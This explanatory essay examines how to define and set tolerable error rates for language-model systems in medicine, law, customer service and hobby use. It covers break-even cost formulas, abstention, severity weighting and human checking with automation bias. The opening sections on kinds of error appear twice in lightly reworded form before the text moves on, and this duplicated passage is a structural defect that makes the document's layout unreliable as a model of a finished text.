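# Setting acceptable error rates for AI in medicine, law, customer service and hobby use

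## What counts as an error, and what does an error rate measure?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Much of that text is correct, but the false parts tend to read as smoothly as the rest. Doctors use these systems to draft notes, lawyers use them to look up rules, companies use them to answer customers, and many people ask them about gardening or chess. Anyone who uses one has to decide, openly or by default, how often it may be wrong. The *tolerable error rate* is the highest error rate at which using the system is still better than not using it. Calculating that rate requires deciding what counts as an error and what to divide the number of errors by, and people disagree about both.

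### Kinds of error

Notes of doctors' consultations illustrate the kinds of error well because they can be checked against a recording. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) had five practising clinicians listen to 57 mock consultations and correct the notes that AI models had written from the transcripts. Those models are long out of date, but the error categories are still useful.

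A *factual error* is a statement that is false or unsupported by its source. For example, one note listed the patient's brother as having diabetes instead of the patient's mother. A *fabrication* is a factual error in which the system invents something. Another note contained the phrase "at home and in a private place", which nobody in the consultation had mentioned. People often call this a hallucination, though many researchers use that word for any factual error.

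An *omission* is a failure to include something the text needed to be safe or correct. For example, one note left out that the patient was unable to open their bowels. Omissions are easy to overlook because there is no false sentence to point at. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools on requests for specialist medical advice. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A test that only checked whether each sentence was true would have missed most of these severe errors.

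*Severity* is how much harm an error would do if someone acted on it. A tenfold mistake in a drug dose is severe, while a wrong job title in the same note hardly matters. *Abstention* is when the system declines to answer or passes the question to a person, for instance by leaving the allergies line blank and asking the doctor to fill it in.

The two halves of the definition of a factual error can come apart. A system that faithfully copies a wrong figure from a database has made a supported statement that is false, and one that answers from memory may make an unsupported statement that is true. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, separated the two by checking each claim first against the material that the system had retrieved and then against outside evidence. They put 230 real financial requests to 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. With OpenAI's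 GPT-6 Astra, 14.78% of the claims were true but had no support in what the system had looked up. The researchers reserve the word hallucination for claims that fail both checks, so their figures leave out some factual errors, as they point out themselves. They probably leave out some fabrications too. A claim fails the second check only if evidence contradicts it, and often nothing exists that could contradict an invention. (The definition of fabrication in *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of hallucinations, turns on exactly this: the content is unverifiable.)

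An error rate can change greatly depending on what counts as an error. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that look up passages of law and have a language model answer from them. For one system built on GPT-5, 36.2% of answers about the EU's data protection regulation contained a claim that was unsupported or contradicted. When only contradicted claims were counted, the figure was 5.3%. I would not rely on the exact gap, because for some of the other systems the rate for contradicted claims alone is higher than the rate for both kinds together, which should be impossible if both rest on the same comparison.

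## What counts as an error, and what does an error rate measure?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Much of that text is correct, but some is false, and the false parts tend to read as smoothly as the rest. Doctors use these systems to draft notes, lawyers use them to look up rules, companies use them to answer customers, and many people ask them about hobbies such as gardening or chess. Anyone who uses one has to decide, openly or by default, how often it may be wrong. The *tolerable error rate* is the highest error rate at which using the system is still better than not using it. To calculate that rate, we first have to decide what counts as an error and what to divide the number of errors by, and people disagree about both.

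### Kinds of error

Notes of doctors' consultations are useful for studying kinds of error because they can be checked against a recording when one exists. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five practising clinicians listened to 57 mock consultations and corrected notes that AI models had written from the transcripts. Those models are long out of date, but the study's error categories are still useful.

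A *factual error* is a statement that is false or unsupported by the source it relies on. One note recorded that the patient's brother had diabetes, when in fact the mother did. A *fabrication* is a factual error in which the system invents something. Another note contained the phrase "at home and in a private place", which nobody in the consultation had mentioned. People often call this a hallucination, though many researchers use that word for any factual error.

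An *omission* is the absence of something the text needed to be safe or correct, as when a note left out that the patient was unable to open their bowels. Omissions are easy to forget because there is no false sentence to point at, but they can account for most of the danger. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools on requests for specialist medical advice. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A test that only checked whether each sentence was true would have missed most of those errors.

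*Severity* is how much harm an error would do if someone acted on it. In a patient's note, a tenfold mistake in a drug dose is severe, while a wrong job title hardly matters. *Abstention* is when the system declines to answer or passes the question to a person, for instance by leaving the allergies line blank and asking the doctor to fill it in.

The two halves of the definition of a factual error can come apart. A system that faithfully copies a wrong figure from a database has made a supported statement that is false, and one that answers from memory may make an unsupported statement that is true. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, separated the two by checking claims against the material that the system had retrieved and, where that did not settle the matter, against outside evidence. They put 230 real financial requests to 18 combinations of a model and the software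 that runs it. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 14.78% of the claims were true but had no support in what the system had looked up. The researchers reserve the word hallucination for claims that lack such support and that outside evidence refutes, so their figures leave out some factual errors, as they point out themselves. The figures probably leave out some fabrications too, because often nothing exists that could contradict an invention. (The definition of fabrication in *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of hallucinations, turns on exactly this: nobody can verify the content.)

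The definition of an error can greatly change the measured error rate. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems that look up passages of law and use a language model to answer from them. For one system built on GPT-5, 36.2% of answers about the EU's data protection regulation contained a claim that the evidence contradicted or failed to support. When only contradicted claims counted as errors, the figure was 5.3%. The exact size of this gap is somewhat uncertain, because for a few of the other systems the rate for contradicted claims alone is higher than the rate for both kinds together, which should be impossible if both rest on the same comparison.

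A statement can also be true and still mislead. Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen who works on text generation, gives the example of a basketball report in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025). The report names one team's top scorer, then says that a second player "added" 15 points. The second player did score 15, but for the opposing team. Reiter would count this as an error because it leaves the reader with a false belief. Others would not, and the clinicians in the consultation study could not fully agree even on plainer cases. Their agreement was 0.54 for counts of incorrect statements and 0.37 for counts of omissions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0.67 is usually considered the lowest acceptable value. Every error rate is therefore somewhat uncertain, whatever method is used to find the errors, because people can disagree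 about what to count.

### Claims, answers and harmful answers

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and each answer makes 20 claims, where a claim is a single statement that someone could check on its own. Reviewers check all 2,000 claims and find 30 false ones, spread over 18 answers. In 3 of those answers, an error could harm someone who acted on it.

| What the checkers count | Calculation | Error rate |
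|---|---|---|
| False claims | 30 of 2,000 claims | 1.5% |
| Answers with at least one false claim | 18 of 100 answers | 18% |
| Answers with a harmful error | 3 of 100 answers | 3% |

All of these figures are correct for the same 100 answers, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 98.5% accuracy while a critic truthfully complained that nearly one answer in five contains a falsehood. An editor checking a text line by line may care most about the first row, which shows how sparse the errors are. The second or third is more useful to a customer who reads one answer and acts on it. The third is usually the most relevant to decisions about deployment, but it is also the least reliable, because it depends on someone's judgement of harm and here rests on only three cases.

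The error rate per answer also depends on how long the answers are. If each claim had the same chance *p* of being false, independently of the others, the chance that an answer of *n* claims contains at least one false claim would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1.5%, that is about 7% for 5 claims, 26% for 20 and 78% for 100. A system that starts writing longer answers can therefore raise its error rate per answer without raising its error rate per claim. In the invented example, the rate per answer is 18%, not the 26% the formula gives, because the 30 false claims are clustered in 18 answers.

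Real systems look much like this. In the legal study, another of the GPT-5 systems made 17.9 claims per answer on average. About 1.5% of its claims and 20.1% of its answers were faulty. Half of the faulty answers had only one faulty claim. The rates vary more in *AgenticFinBench*, where between 0.03% and 2.38% of claims were hallucinations across the 18 combinations, but between 0.9% and 47.0% of responses contained at least one. The combination ranked fourth for overall quality had hallucinations in 41.7% of its responses, compared with 3.0% for the top-ranked combination.

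### When the system declines to answer

If the invented system declines 20 of the 100 questions, its error rate depends on which 20 it declines and on whether the denominator is all 100 questions or only the 80 it answers.

| The 20 questions it declines | Flawed answers left | Share of 100 questions asked | Share of 80 answers given | Share of all responses that were not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
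| Picked at random | about 14 | 14% | 18% | 42% |
| 10 that it would have got wrong, 10 right | 8 | 8% | 10% | 29% |
| 20 that it would have got right | 18 | 18% | 22.5% | 47% |
| All 18 that it would have got wrong, 2 right | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, declining at random lowers the error rate per question from 18% to 14%, although the system has not become any better at telling what it knows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* and recommend always giving two numbers: *coverage*, the share of questions answered, and *risk*, the error rate among those answers. They compare a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy with one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Per question asked, the first model is wrong 0.05% of the time and the second 8%, but the first correctly answers fewer than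 5 questions in 100 and the second 72. These numbers don't show which model is better at knowing when to stop, since the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of.

The last column follows the "hallucination rate" in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully right, including declined ones. The table treats an answer with any false claim as wrong. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of AI memory in healthcare, uses nearly the same formula. The rate is a reasonable measure of how often a system answers wrongly instead of declining when it can't answer correctly, but a poor guide to how often its users will read something false. A system that never declined and made one mistake in a thousand answers would score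 100%. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right on AA-Omniscience (68%), while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

In practice, AI systems often only roughly pick out the right questions to decline. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), an instruction to abstain made small models withhold 378 answers that they had given before. By a strict test, 54.2% of these had been wrong and 45.8% right. That is close to an even split, but if most of the models' original answers were right, the withheld ones were wrong more often than average. Larger models differ widely in how readily they decline. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight models took multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, one ChatGPT model never declined and another declined 63.0%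 of the time. When the researchers replaced the correct option with a wrong one, abstention rose by only about 5 percentage points on average.

A reply that declines to answer can still contain errors. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that do not exist and reviewed 64 replies in which the model had abstained. In 17.2% of them, the model had added something false about a related subject. Even when abstaining is right, somebody still has to deal with the question.

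### What tolerance depends on

A reader asked Reiter whether people would accept some errors in ChatGPT's texts. He replied in February 2023, in *How accurate do chatGPT texts need to be?*, that there is no general answer, because it depends on what the text is for, whether someone checks it, and the type of error. He did not present this view as new.

Reiter's main example is the consultation summary, which his student Francesco Moramarco was working on. Wrongly recording that the patient is vomiting is a critical error, because it could change the patient's care, but wrongly recording that the patient's wife is vomiting probably is not. Reiter thinks the final note in the patient's record must contain no critical errors, though a small number of non-critical ones might be tolerable in practice. The study behind the example defines a critical error as one that would lead to medico-legal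 liability. Its appendix includes a very similar pair of errors from a note written by a doctor. The doctor recorded bilious vomiting, which the patient had not described, and also recorded that the patient's wife and children were vomiting, when only one child had been sick. Only the first error counted as critical. Which errors are critical can also depend on the case. If the doctor suspects something infectious, it may matter a good deal who else in the house is ill.

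Reiter's limit applies to the final note, after a doctor has corrected the draft. He thinks errors are probably acceptable when a system offers suggestions to a human writer, and much less acceptable when its text goes straight to the reader. When a person corrects the system's drafts, errors are acceptable if that person can reliably find and fix them in a reasonable time, which is a big assumption. Some errors are obvious, such as the wind direction of "NWAL" in a weather forecast ChatGPT once wrote for Reiter. Others are harder to spot. ChatGPT also gave him the number of general-purpose registers (small storage slots) in a common type of processor as 32, when it is 31, and he doubted that a student would notice.

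Reiter also considers what the text is used for. He contrasts medical records with cover letters for job applications, where human authors bend the truth anyway, and puts sports reports somewhere between the two. His sample errors come from a chatbot several generations old, but his argument does not depend on them. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a mistake about a patient's symptoms is still just as serious.

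Reiter concluded in 2025 that the system with more errors may therefore be the better one. Suppose the invented system gives 18 flawed answers, 3 of them harmful, and a rival gives 10 flawed answers, 6 of them harmful. The rival is worse for a hospital, though it has the lower overall error rate, which is the figure usually reported. Some tests now weight errors by severity. The financial benchmark deducts 3 points for a minor error, 12 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. Whoever designs the test has to judge what the weights should be, and a bank and a private saver might well choose different ones. A fuller treatment would replace the points with the actual cost of each mistake.

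### Who decides

Reiter's three factors leave open who gets to weigh them. The company selling a system, the professional who signs the document, a regulator and the patient or client who bears the harm may each accept a different error rate. Regulators have so far tended to ask for accuracy in general. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) report that data protection authorities in Britain and the EU treat accuracy as a main remedy for hallucination, and they argue that this is too narrow. They worry partly that users will question a system less the more accurate it appears, and so be more likely to miss the remaining errors. They don't measure this effect, but if they are right, a lower error rate in the drafts may not mean a proportionally lower one in the work people rely on.

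The question is who decides what error rate is acceptable, on what grounds, and with what proof. The grounds might be the harm mistakes cause, how often people doing the same work make mistakes, or the limits regulators have set for other technologies. The proof has to be a test that fixes the definition of an error, the unit being counted and the treatment of declined questions before anyone sees the results. Someone who chose these afterwards could report almost any figure from 1.5% to 18% for the 100 answers above.

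## How can a tolerable error rate be derived from the cost of mistakes?

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let an AI system draft its consultation notes. Each correct draft saves a doctor some time, and each error that stays in the record may harm a patient. If the hospital can measure both in the same unit, such as money, it can calculate the error rate at which the harm cancels out the benefit. A law firm or a chess club can do the same calculation. The inputs are often little better than guesses, though, and some people think certain harms shouldn't be weighed this way at all.

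### The break-even rate

Call the error rate *e*. Four other quantities matter, each measured per output:

- *b* is how much more a correct output is worth than the alternative, meaning whatever people would do without the system.
- *c* is the cost of an error that gets through to someone who relies on it.
- *d* is the catch rate, the share of errors that a check finds before anyone relies on the output.
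- *k* is the cost of checking one output, whether or not it contains an error.

A share 1 − *e* of the outputs are correct, and each of these is worth *b*. Of the faulty ones, the check catches a share *d*. Assume that catching an error puts everyone back where they would have been without the system, so that a caught error brings neither gain nor loss apart from the cost of the check. The remaining errors, a share *e*(1 − *d*) of all outputs, get through and cost *c* each. The average value of an output is then

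(1 − *e*)*b* − *e*(1 − *d*)*c* − *k*

Using the system pays when this is above zero. Moving everything that contains *e* to one side gives *b* − *k* > *e*(*b* + (1 − *d*)*c*), and therefore

*e* < (*b* − *k*) / (*b* + (1 − *d*)*c*)

The right-hand side is the *break-even rate*. The table gives this rate for four uses, assuming for now that there is no checking, so *d* and *k* are both zero. All the values and costs are invented.

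| Use | Value of a correct output (*b*) | Cost of an error (*c*) | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Customer service | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| Law | 200 | 20,000 | 1% |
| Medicine | 50 | 100,000 | 0.05% |

The break-even rate is the maximum tolerable error rate, not a target, because a system with exactly that rate is worth no more than having no system. There is also no reason to accept a system when a better one is available at the same price.

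The break-even rate depends only on the ratio of *c* to *b*. When *c* is much larger than *b*, the rate is close to *b*/*c*, so someone who misjudges *c* by a factor of ten will misjudge the tolerable rate by about the same factor. The alternative to using the AI matters just as much, because it affects *b*. If no doctor were available and a correct medical output were therefore worth 1,000 instead of 50, the tolerable rate would rise from 0.05% to about 1%, even though errors would be just as dangerous.

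The error rate and the cost must also refer to the same errors. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 18 contained a false claim but only 3 contained a harmful one. A hospital that multiplied 18% by the cost of a harmful error would overstate the damage sixfold.

### What a check is worth

If a doctor reads every draft and catches 95% of the errors, only one error in twenty reaches the record. The medical break-even rate becomes 50 / (50 + 0.05 × 100,000), or about 1%, which is twenty times higher than before. The break-even rate falls to 0.5% if the doctor catches 90% of the errors and rises to 4.8% if the doctor catches 99%, so it matters a lot whether human checkers get anywhere near 95% in practice.

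The time a doctor spends checking also has a cost. If checking costs 20 per note, the tolerable error rate falls from 1% to 0.6%. If it costs 50 or more, no error rate is low enough, because even a flawless system would save no more than the checking costs. Cook's *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* plots the cost of errors against the cost of checking. Image generation is usually low on both, since errors do little harm and anyone can see whether a picture looks right. The uses to avoid are those where errors are serious and checking is expensive.

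A check is worth having when the harm it prevents, *e* × *d* × *c*, exceeds its cost *k*. If the medical system improves until it errs in only 0.01% of notes, a check that catches 95% of errors prevents about 9.5 of harm per note. At a cost of 20, the check is no longer worth having, so by this reasoning the hospital should stop checking. Many doctors would find that hard to accept, and the objections to averages below partly support them. The same logic applies to choosing between checks. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical model of AI systems that work in several steps, derives the rule that a stronger check is worth its extra cost only if the additional errors it catches would have done more harm than that. In that model a check catches only errors inherited from earlier steps, so even a perfect check has limited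 value if most errors arise in the current step.

### Deciding answer by answer

The break-even rate is an average over all outputs, but a system can decline some questions and answer others. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) is the classic treatment of this option for pattern-recognition machines. In Chow's cost model, a wrong answer has one cost and declining has another, usually smaller, and the best policy is to decline whenever the expected loss from answering is greater than the cost of declining. In a worked case from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), an error costs 1 and declining costs 0.2, so the machine should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. It should answer whether that probability is 88% or 96%, so the probability only needs to be estimated accurately enough to tell whether it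 exceeds 80%.

With *b* and *c* as in the break-even formula, an answer with probability *p* of being correct is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. If declining is worth nothing, the system should answer when its chance of being wrong, 1 − *p*, is below *b*/(*b* + *c*). This is the break-even rate without checking, applied to one answer at a time. If declining has a cost *a*, because the customer has to wait for a person, the limit rises to (*b* + *a*)/(*b* + *c*). Setting *a* to 2 raises the customer service limit from 4.8% to 6.7%.

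A system that does more harm than good overall can still be worth using if it answers only the questions it is likely to get right. Suppose a customer service system receives 1,000 questions and gets 1% of the 800 easy ones and 30% of the 200 hard ones wrong. If it answers them all, it makes 68 errors, a rate of 6.8%, and loses 2,140. If it answers only the easy ones, it makes 8 errors and gains 3,160. A good average can also hide a group of questions on which the system does more harm than good.

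Doctors have their own version of this rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out and revises Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, which recommends treating a patient when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This is the same formula, with *B* in place of *b* and *H* in place of *c*. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples from practice. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

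### Telling the model the threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed putting such a rule into the questions that developers use to test language models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", which makes guessing the best strategy. Their remedy is to state a *confidence target* *t* in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1, 75% means 3 and 90% means 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle one, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version.)

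The penalty corresponds to *c*/*b*, so the ratios for the four invented uses convert directly into penalties and targets. Hobby use has a penalty of 1 and a target of 50%. Customer service has a penalty of 20 and a target of about 95%, law 100 and 99%, and medicine 2,000 and 99.95%. The largest penalty in the proposal's own examples is 9, which is lower than the one for customer service.

Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harms, but that this is impractical because it depends on the problem, the application and the users. They don't claim that their own penalties measure harm. The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the example that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. This variation is a good reason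 not to build one threshold into a general test. It is a weaker objection to a harm-based threshold for a hospital or an airline, which knows what its system is for and can at least estimate the harm errors would do.

A bigger difficulty is that models don't reliably follow a stated threshold. In the 2026 paper, four leading models from late 2025 declined more often as the threshold rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so declining every question would have scored higher. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raised the stated penalty as far as 100 and found that models still answered almost everything. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found much the same with 11 models, including on medical exam questions.

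Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, distinguished abstaining often from following a threshold. When Moon told small open models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average share of questions they declined rose from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point, so the models were reacting to the wording and not to the stakes. In a separate test, Moon told them how likely their answer was to be correct, and they still barely responded to the threshold. These experiments don't cover the newest models of late 2026, which may do better, but anyone who wants a threshold followed should test for it and not assume that a cautious-looking model is applying it.

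Alternatively, software outside the model can apply the threshold by withholding any answer whose confidence score is too low. Wang and colleagues tried this on a very hard exam, using the models' own stated confidence. At penalties of 10 and above, it improved the scores of all ten models, but every score stayed below zero, mostly because the stated confidence was far too high. (The stated confidence of Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 89% and was typically about 50 percentage points away from its actual accuracy.) *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, had already shown that Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the probabilities fed into it are wrong.

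Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, avoid relying on the stated probabilities by using a confidence score only to rank answers. They check a sample of answers against the truth and pick the most permissive cut-off at which the error rate, with a margin for chance, stays under a limit the user has chosen. This works as long as future questions resemble the sample, but strict limits leave many questions unanswered. One small model, wrong on 16% of trivia questions when it answered them all, could answer about 85% of them under a limit of 15%, 52% under a limit of 10% and 24% under a limit of 5%. In about a third of the trials at 5%, no cut-off met the limit. Even 5% is slightly looser than the invented customer service figure and a hundred times looser than the medical one. Better models would do better, but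 a given system may still be unable to meet a break-even rate, and then the choice is to add a check or not use the system.

### Whose costs count

Everything so far has treated *c* as known. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, show how an organisation might estimate it, with medical diagnosis as their example. They assume that a doctor makes about 100,000 diagnoses for every malpractice suit, that 1 diagnosis in 100 is wrong, and that two thirds of suits involve a real error. That comes to one such suit for every 1,500 errors. With an average payout of about $500,000, each error costs $333. (Elsewhere in the same passage they put it at about $1,000.)

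This is a sensible estimate of what errors cost the organisation that pays the claims, but it leaves out the losses of patients who never sue, who are nearly all the patients in the calculation. With $333 as *c* and the invented 50 as *b*, the medical break-even rate would be 13%, about 260 times the figure in the table. The whole difference comes from whose losses are included in *c*. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as what the organisation deploying the system would pay to avoid it, so an organisation that doesn't bear the harm can follow their method correctly and still get an answer that its patients would reject.

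The obvious fix is to count everyone's losses, but this leaves a question of fairness, because total benefits can exceed total harms even when one group gets the benefits and another gets the harms. Conventional risk analysis allows this, since it compares only the totals. Ethics committees that review clinical trials apply a stricter test, under which the benefits to each participant must outweigh the risks to that same participant. A drafting system that saves a clinic money but gives patients only a small new risk could pass the conventional test and fail the stricter one.

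### When a few errors do most of the harm

The cost *c* is also an average, so a few very severe errors can largely determine it, and a small sample may miss them. Suppose that of every 1,000 medical errors that get through, 980 cost 100 each and 20 cost 5 million each. The average is close to the 100,000 in the table, but the 20 severe errors account for 99.9% of the harm. A random sample of 100 errors would have a more than one in eight chance of containing none of the severe ones. A hospital with such a sample would estimate *c* at 100 and the break-even rate at 33%.

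Even with *c* estimated correctly, using one limit for all errors can lead to the wrong decision. A system with errors in 0.04% of its notes passes the 0.05% limit, but if all of those errors are severe, it causes an average of 2,000 in harm per note. Another system, with minor errors in 5% of notes and a severe one in every 200,000, has an error rate about 100 times the limit but is still worth having. Its severe errors cost an average of 25 per note and its minor ones 7.5, including the lost benefit, which leaves 17.5 of the original benefit of 50.

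The solution is to set one limit for minor errors and a much lower one for severe errors, which matches Reiter's distinction between critical and non-critical errors. Somebody then has to measure how severe a system's errors are, which is considerably harder than counting them. The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues can't help with this because it treats all wrong answers alike, as they acknowledge in both versions of their paper.

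Some people would go further and give disasters more weight than their average cost. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that on the standard view a 1 in 10 chance of killing someone is five times as bad as a 1 in 50 chance. But people often give avoiding a very large accident higher priority than this multiplication supports. It is hard to say whether that is a mistake or a reasonable preference, but the question matters for AI because many hospitals may use the same model, and a flaw in it could cause the same severe error in all of them at once.

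### Harms without a price

Some costs are very hard to estimate. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the example of the psychological and social costs to a woman with a high genetic risk of breast cancer who has both breasts removed as a precaution. The cost of a death is even harder to estimate, and nobody can reverse a death. By contrast, a company that gives a customer the wrong refund can pay the difference later. The break-even formula still treats both losses as amounts that enough small gains can offset.

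Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that any error limit implies a price, even if nobody states it. If the hospital rejects the calculation and declares that 0.001% of notes may contain an error, then with *b* at 50 it is acting as if each error cost about 5 million. A limit of zero implies an infinite price and would rule out human doctors too. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends evidence-based values for preventing a death partly for consistency, so that departments don't spend heavily on one risk while neglecting another that is cheaper to reduce. This is a strong argument for acknowledging the trade-off, but it doesn't show that the price is right or that the people at risk would agree to it.

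Patients may well disagree about how much a harmful error matters. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors have not used the threshold model widely, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those doctors use in practice. They suggest this is partly because people don't weigh benefits and harms equally, and they add a factor for how heavily a given patient weighs the harm of treatment. The same factor could multiply *c*. Someone who minds a harmful error twice as much as the hospital assumed would tolerate about half the error rate. But a hospital has to set one rate for all its patients, so it can't satisfy each of them.

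### Small rates and large numbers

The break-even error rate is the same for a clinic that writes 100 notes a year and a health service that writes 10 million. With a 0.05% error rate and no checking, the health service would let 5,000 costly errors into its records each year. With a 1% error rate and a check that catches 95% of errors, it would make 100,000 errors and let 5,000 through. Both arrangements break even on the invented figures, but 5,000 people may be harmed each year.

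A cap on total harm deals with this directly. If the health service allowed at most 100 such errors a year to get through, the limit would be 1 in 100,000 notes. With the same check, the drafts could then have an error rate of at most 0.02%. But the cap becomes stricter per note as the volume grows, even though each note is as useful as before. If the old way of writing notes caused more errors than the cap allows, stopping the system at the cap would increase the number of victims. A cap therefore seems more useful as a point where the health service must pause and investigate than as a measure of whether the system is worth using.

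Rights set a different kind of limit, because they apply even when the total is favourable. Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from the position that everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk, meaning one that holds unless something outweighs it. Hansson thinks a favourable total doesn't outweigh it, and that exposure is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. The hospital would have to show that its patients, and not just the hospital, gain from the drafting system, perhaps through longer appointments or shorter waits. Some such exception is needed because the right would otherwise forbid nearly all of medicine, though people can argue about what counts as fair. Even with the exception, the right would rule out some systems that comfortably pass the break-even test.

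Regulators of physical hazards have long combined fixed limits on risk with weighing costs and benefits. A 1992 document on nuclear power stations from Britain's Health and Safety Executive defined three regions of risk, according to the agency's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. In the top region, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and in the bottom region, it is low enough that little more needs doing. In the middle region, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the balance of costs and benefits determines how much reduction is enough only in this region. A hospital could do something similar by first setting a limit on severe errors, then calculating a break-even rate only for the systems that meet it.

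## How far can human checking make up for machine error?

In the break-even calculation, a hospital whose doctors caught 95% of the errors in its AI drafts could tolerate about twenty times as many errors in those drafts as a hospital that checked nothing. Many real deployments rely on this kind of reasoning, usually without figures. *Regulating the drafting fiction* analysed official guidance on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. It found that the guidance was most consistent in calling for the clinician to verify the draft. *One note in three* (2026) audited three commercial scribes and found failures in between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes, depending on the standard applied. Whether a clinician's sign-off corrects these failures depends on how many of them the clinician notices.

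### How many errors people catch

Catch rates are easiest to measure when researchers plant the errors, because they then know how many there are to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published rates for omissions. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* and a review, *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, give figures for errors in radiology reports.

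| Who checked | What they looked for | Share found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Planted omissions and objective errors | about 25–33% | Fox and colleagues |
| Clinicians with the source text beside them | Omissions | 50.4% | Fox and colleagues |
| Twelve radiologists | Missing words | 61.8% on average (range 42–92%) | Fox and colleagues |
| Non-physicians | Errors in radiology reports | 38% | *Error Detection and Correction* |
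| Non-radiologists | The same | 66% | *Error Detection and Correction* |
| Radiologists | The same | 78–80% | *Error Detection and Correction* |
| Senior radiologists | Planted errors in 200 radiology reports | 89.3% | *Agentic artificial intelligence* |

None of these groups reached 95%. The radiologists also knew they were looking for errors, and they probably checked more carefully than a doctor reading the last note of a long day. With the invented medical figures from earlier, an 80% catch rate raises the tolerable error rate from 0.05% to 0.25%, while a 30% catch rate raises it only to 0.07%.

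*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, so these errors may have been easier to spot than a language model's.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't point out. Someone who reviews an AI draft can make both mistakes.

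*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI system, and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong 30% of the time, so the exact figures may not carry over to practice.

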